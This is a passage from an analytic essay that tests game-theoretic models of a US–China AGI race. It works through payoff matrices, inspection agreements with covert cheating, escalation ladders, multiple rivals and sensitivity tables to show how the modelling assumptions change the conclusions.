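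Orthodox decision theory makes the simpler assumption that utility is bounded, so payoffs have a finite ceiling and floor. The game theorist Robert Aumann defended this assumption by arguing that, without a ceiling, some prize would be so great that a person should give up a long and happy life for a gamble with a minute chance of winning it and otherwise certain death. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* accepts Aumann's case against unbounded payoffs but argues that it doesn't rule out infinite ones. Life could be infinitely better than money, provided that nothing is infinitely better than life. This exception doesn't support the jackpot argument, which requires a prize infinitely better than a nation's survival.

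### Very large numbers

Replacing infinity with a million solves the mathematical problem, but most of the practical one remains. If success is worth 1,000,000 in the earlier example, p* falls from 0.72 to 0.000065, so the state should attack even if its chance of success is only one in 15,000. With annihilation at 0 and the status quo at 60, the same value for success implies that the state would accept a 99.994 per cent chance of annihilation in return for the remaining chance of the prize, and no government has ever behaved as if it would accept that gamble.

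If a model values the prize at 1,000,000 and a catastrophe at −1,000,000, racing with a 30 per cent chance of the prize and a 29 per cent chance of catastrophe is worth about 10,000. If the two chances are reversed, it is worth about −10,000. The value of peace and the cost of conflict then hardly affect the decision, which depends on a difference of one percentage point between two probabilities that nobody can estimate to within ten percentage points.

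David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which the expected damage cancels out, is just as sensitive. The cancellation requires both states' systems to be equally safe. If they aren't, the gain from deploying AGI before the rival does is

π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂),

where π₁ and π₂ are the chances that the state's own AGI and its rival's would be safe, V is the prize, I the cost of deployment and D the damage from catastrophe. With π₁ at 0.5, V at 100 and I at 10, the gain is 40 if the rival's system is equally safe, however large D is. But if D is 10,000 and the state thinks its rival's system is one point less safe, the gain jumps to 140. Tan calls the extra 100 a "saviour premium" and says that the heads of several leading AI companies have reasoned this way. If the rival's system is one point *safer*, the same formula gives −60, and the state should let its rival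 go first. So a large enough catastrophe can stop a race after all, but only if one side admits that it is the less careful of the two.

### Adding an option

A two-by-two matrix can also mislead because of what it leaves out. Take the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with "race" in place of "strike", and let each state sign an agreement with inspections. A state that signs slows down only if its rival has signed too. Otherwise it races. Inspections cost each side 5 when the agreement is in force. One state's payoffs are:

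| | Rival holds back | Rival races | Rival signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **State races** | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| **State signs** | 80 | 20 | 55 |

Mutual racing is the only equilibrium without the third option. Adding that option makes mutual signing an equilibrium too, even though neither state has become more trusting or more afraid of catastrophe. Signing is at least as good as racing whatever the rival does.

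A fourth option, signing and then racing in secret, can undermine this. If inspectors catch the cheating state in time, both states race and the cheater gets 15 after paying for inspections. If they don't, it gets 75. Signing and complying, worth 55, is better only if the chance of being caught in time is above one third. Tan also warns that near the end of a race, inspectors may report that one side is about to deploy AGI, and the other may rush out an unsafe system in response.

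New options can also disturb a peace that looked secure. In the assurance game, an open strike on a waiting rival was worth 45, so neither state wanted to give up a status quo worth 60. If covert sabotage of a waiting rival is worth 65, mutual waiting is no longer an equilibrium. Removing that option might not help. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, the deterrence scheme would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable.

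*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) adds an option to Tan's model: a voluntary fund to speed up safety research, financed by the surplus from the race. In the model, a state deploys AGI once the prize exceeds I/π, where π is the chance that AGI is safe, but deployment has a positive expected value only above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region". With I at 10, D at 100 and π at 39 per cent, it covers prizes from 25 to 180. If five years of research at three times the speed raised π to 78 per cent, the region would shrink to prizes between 13 and 42.

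Better research alone would never fully close the gap, because its width is (1 − π)D/π, which reaches zero only when safety is certain. Sharing the prize could close it, and by Tan's formula the gap disappears on the original figures if the loser is sure of about 46 per cent of the winnings. However, a winner with a decisive advantage would have little reason to share them, which is the commitment problem again.

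### Many steps

Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) describes a ladder with 44 rungs, from a show of crisis to an uncontrolled nuclear war. Kahn wanted planners to see the many choices between peace and catastrophe, and the thresholds between groups of rungs, such as the first use of nuclear weapons. In a model with a single act called escalation, the first rung and the last count as the same act.

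Including intermediate steps can reverse the model's advice. Suppose that p is 0.6 in the original example. An all-out attack is worth 49, so the state should keep the status quo, which is worth 60. But suppose that it could first make a small cyberattack, which would reduce its payoff by 4 but reveal whether a full attack would work. If a full attack would work, the state launches it and gets 85, minus the 4. Otherwise, it stops and keeps its 60, minus the 4. Making the small cyberattack first is therefore worth 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 60 − 4 = 71, which is more than the status quo.

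That figure assumes the state can stop where it likes. But the small attack might set off a war that ends in failure, worth −5 before the cost of the cyberattack. If the chance of that is above about 14 per cent, the small attack is a mistake. A model with only two options would leave out both the appeal and the danger of a small attack.

### Adding players

Other states besides the United States and China are in the race, and restraint that is safe between two states can be unsafe among several. Suppose that a state should wait only if it is at least 57 per cent sure that its rivals will hold back, as in the assurance game, and that one defector would do the full damage. A state that is 90 per cent sure of its only rival can wait. If it faces six rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all six do so is only 53 per cent, and it should not wait.

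Some results hold for any number of competitors. Tan notes that when AGI would endanger everyone equally, the damage cancels out between any two competitors.

Companies make many of the decisions that a two-state model assigns to governments. A president who wanted to slow down might lack the legal power to make American developers do so, and Beijing might read their continued progress as bad faith. Third states host data centres and make essential equipment. An attack on an American data centre in the Gulf is also an attack on the host country, and a two-player matrix leaves out that country's response. If AGI mainly helps small groups to do great harm, as Fearon fears in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the most dangerous players might not be states.

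### Testing a conclusion

The models can still be useful despite these limitations. To write one down, an analyst has to say what escalation means and who is choosing, which they could leave vague in an essay. A sequence of models like Root's also makes the effect of each assumption easier to see.

A model can also show which unknown quantity matters most. Return to the state with p at 0.6, where escalation is 11 points worse than the status quo, and change one number at a time within a plausible range:

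| Quantity | Range | Escalation minus status quo | Can the choice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, p | 0.4 to 0.9 | −29 to +16 | Yes |
| Status quo, Q | 45 to 65 | +4 to −16 | Yes |
| Success, V | 90 to 110 | −17 to −5 | No |
| Failure, L | 0 to 30 | −15 to −3 | No |
| Cost of conflict, k | 5 to 30 | −1 to −26 | No |

An intelligence service with limited resources should study the chance of success and the future under peace before refining the other three figures. But testing the figures one at a time can make the choice look more secure than it is. Neither a milder defeat (L = 30) nor a less damaging conflict (k = 5) changes the choice alone, but together they put escalation 7 points ahead.

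When the stakes are disputed, reporting the value at which the answer changes is more informative than choosing one value and saying which option is better. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports such thresholds for how bad a catastrophe would be, so a reader who rejects its assumptions about how governments see that harm can still use the thresholds.

Some conclusions hold across the whole range. Suppose escalation means open war between nuclear powers, and everyone agrees its cost is at least 70 on this scale. Even certain victory would then be worth at most 110 − 70 = 40, while the lowest value in the table for the status quo is 45. The state should therefore not start the war, whatever its advisers believe about the odds.
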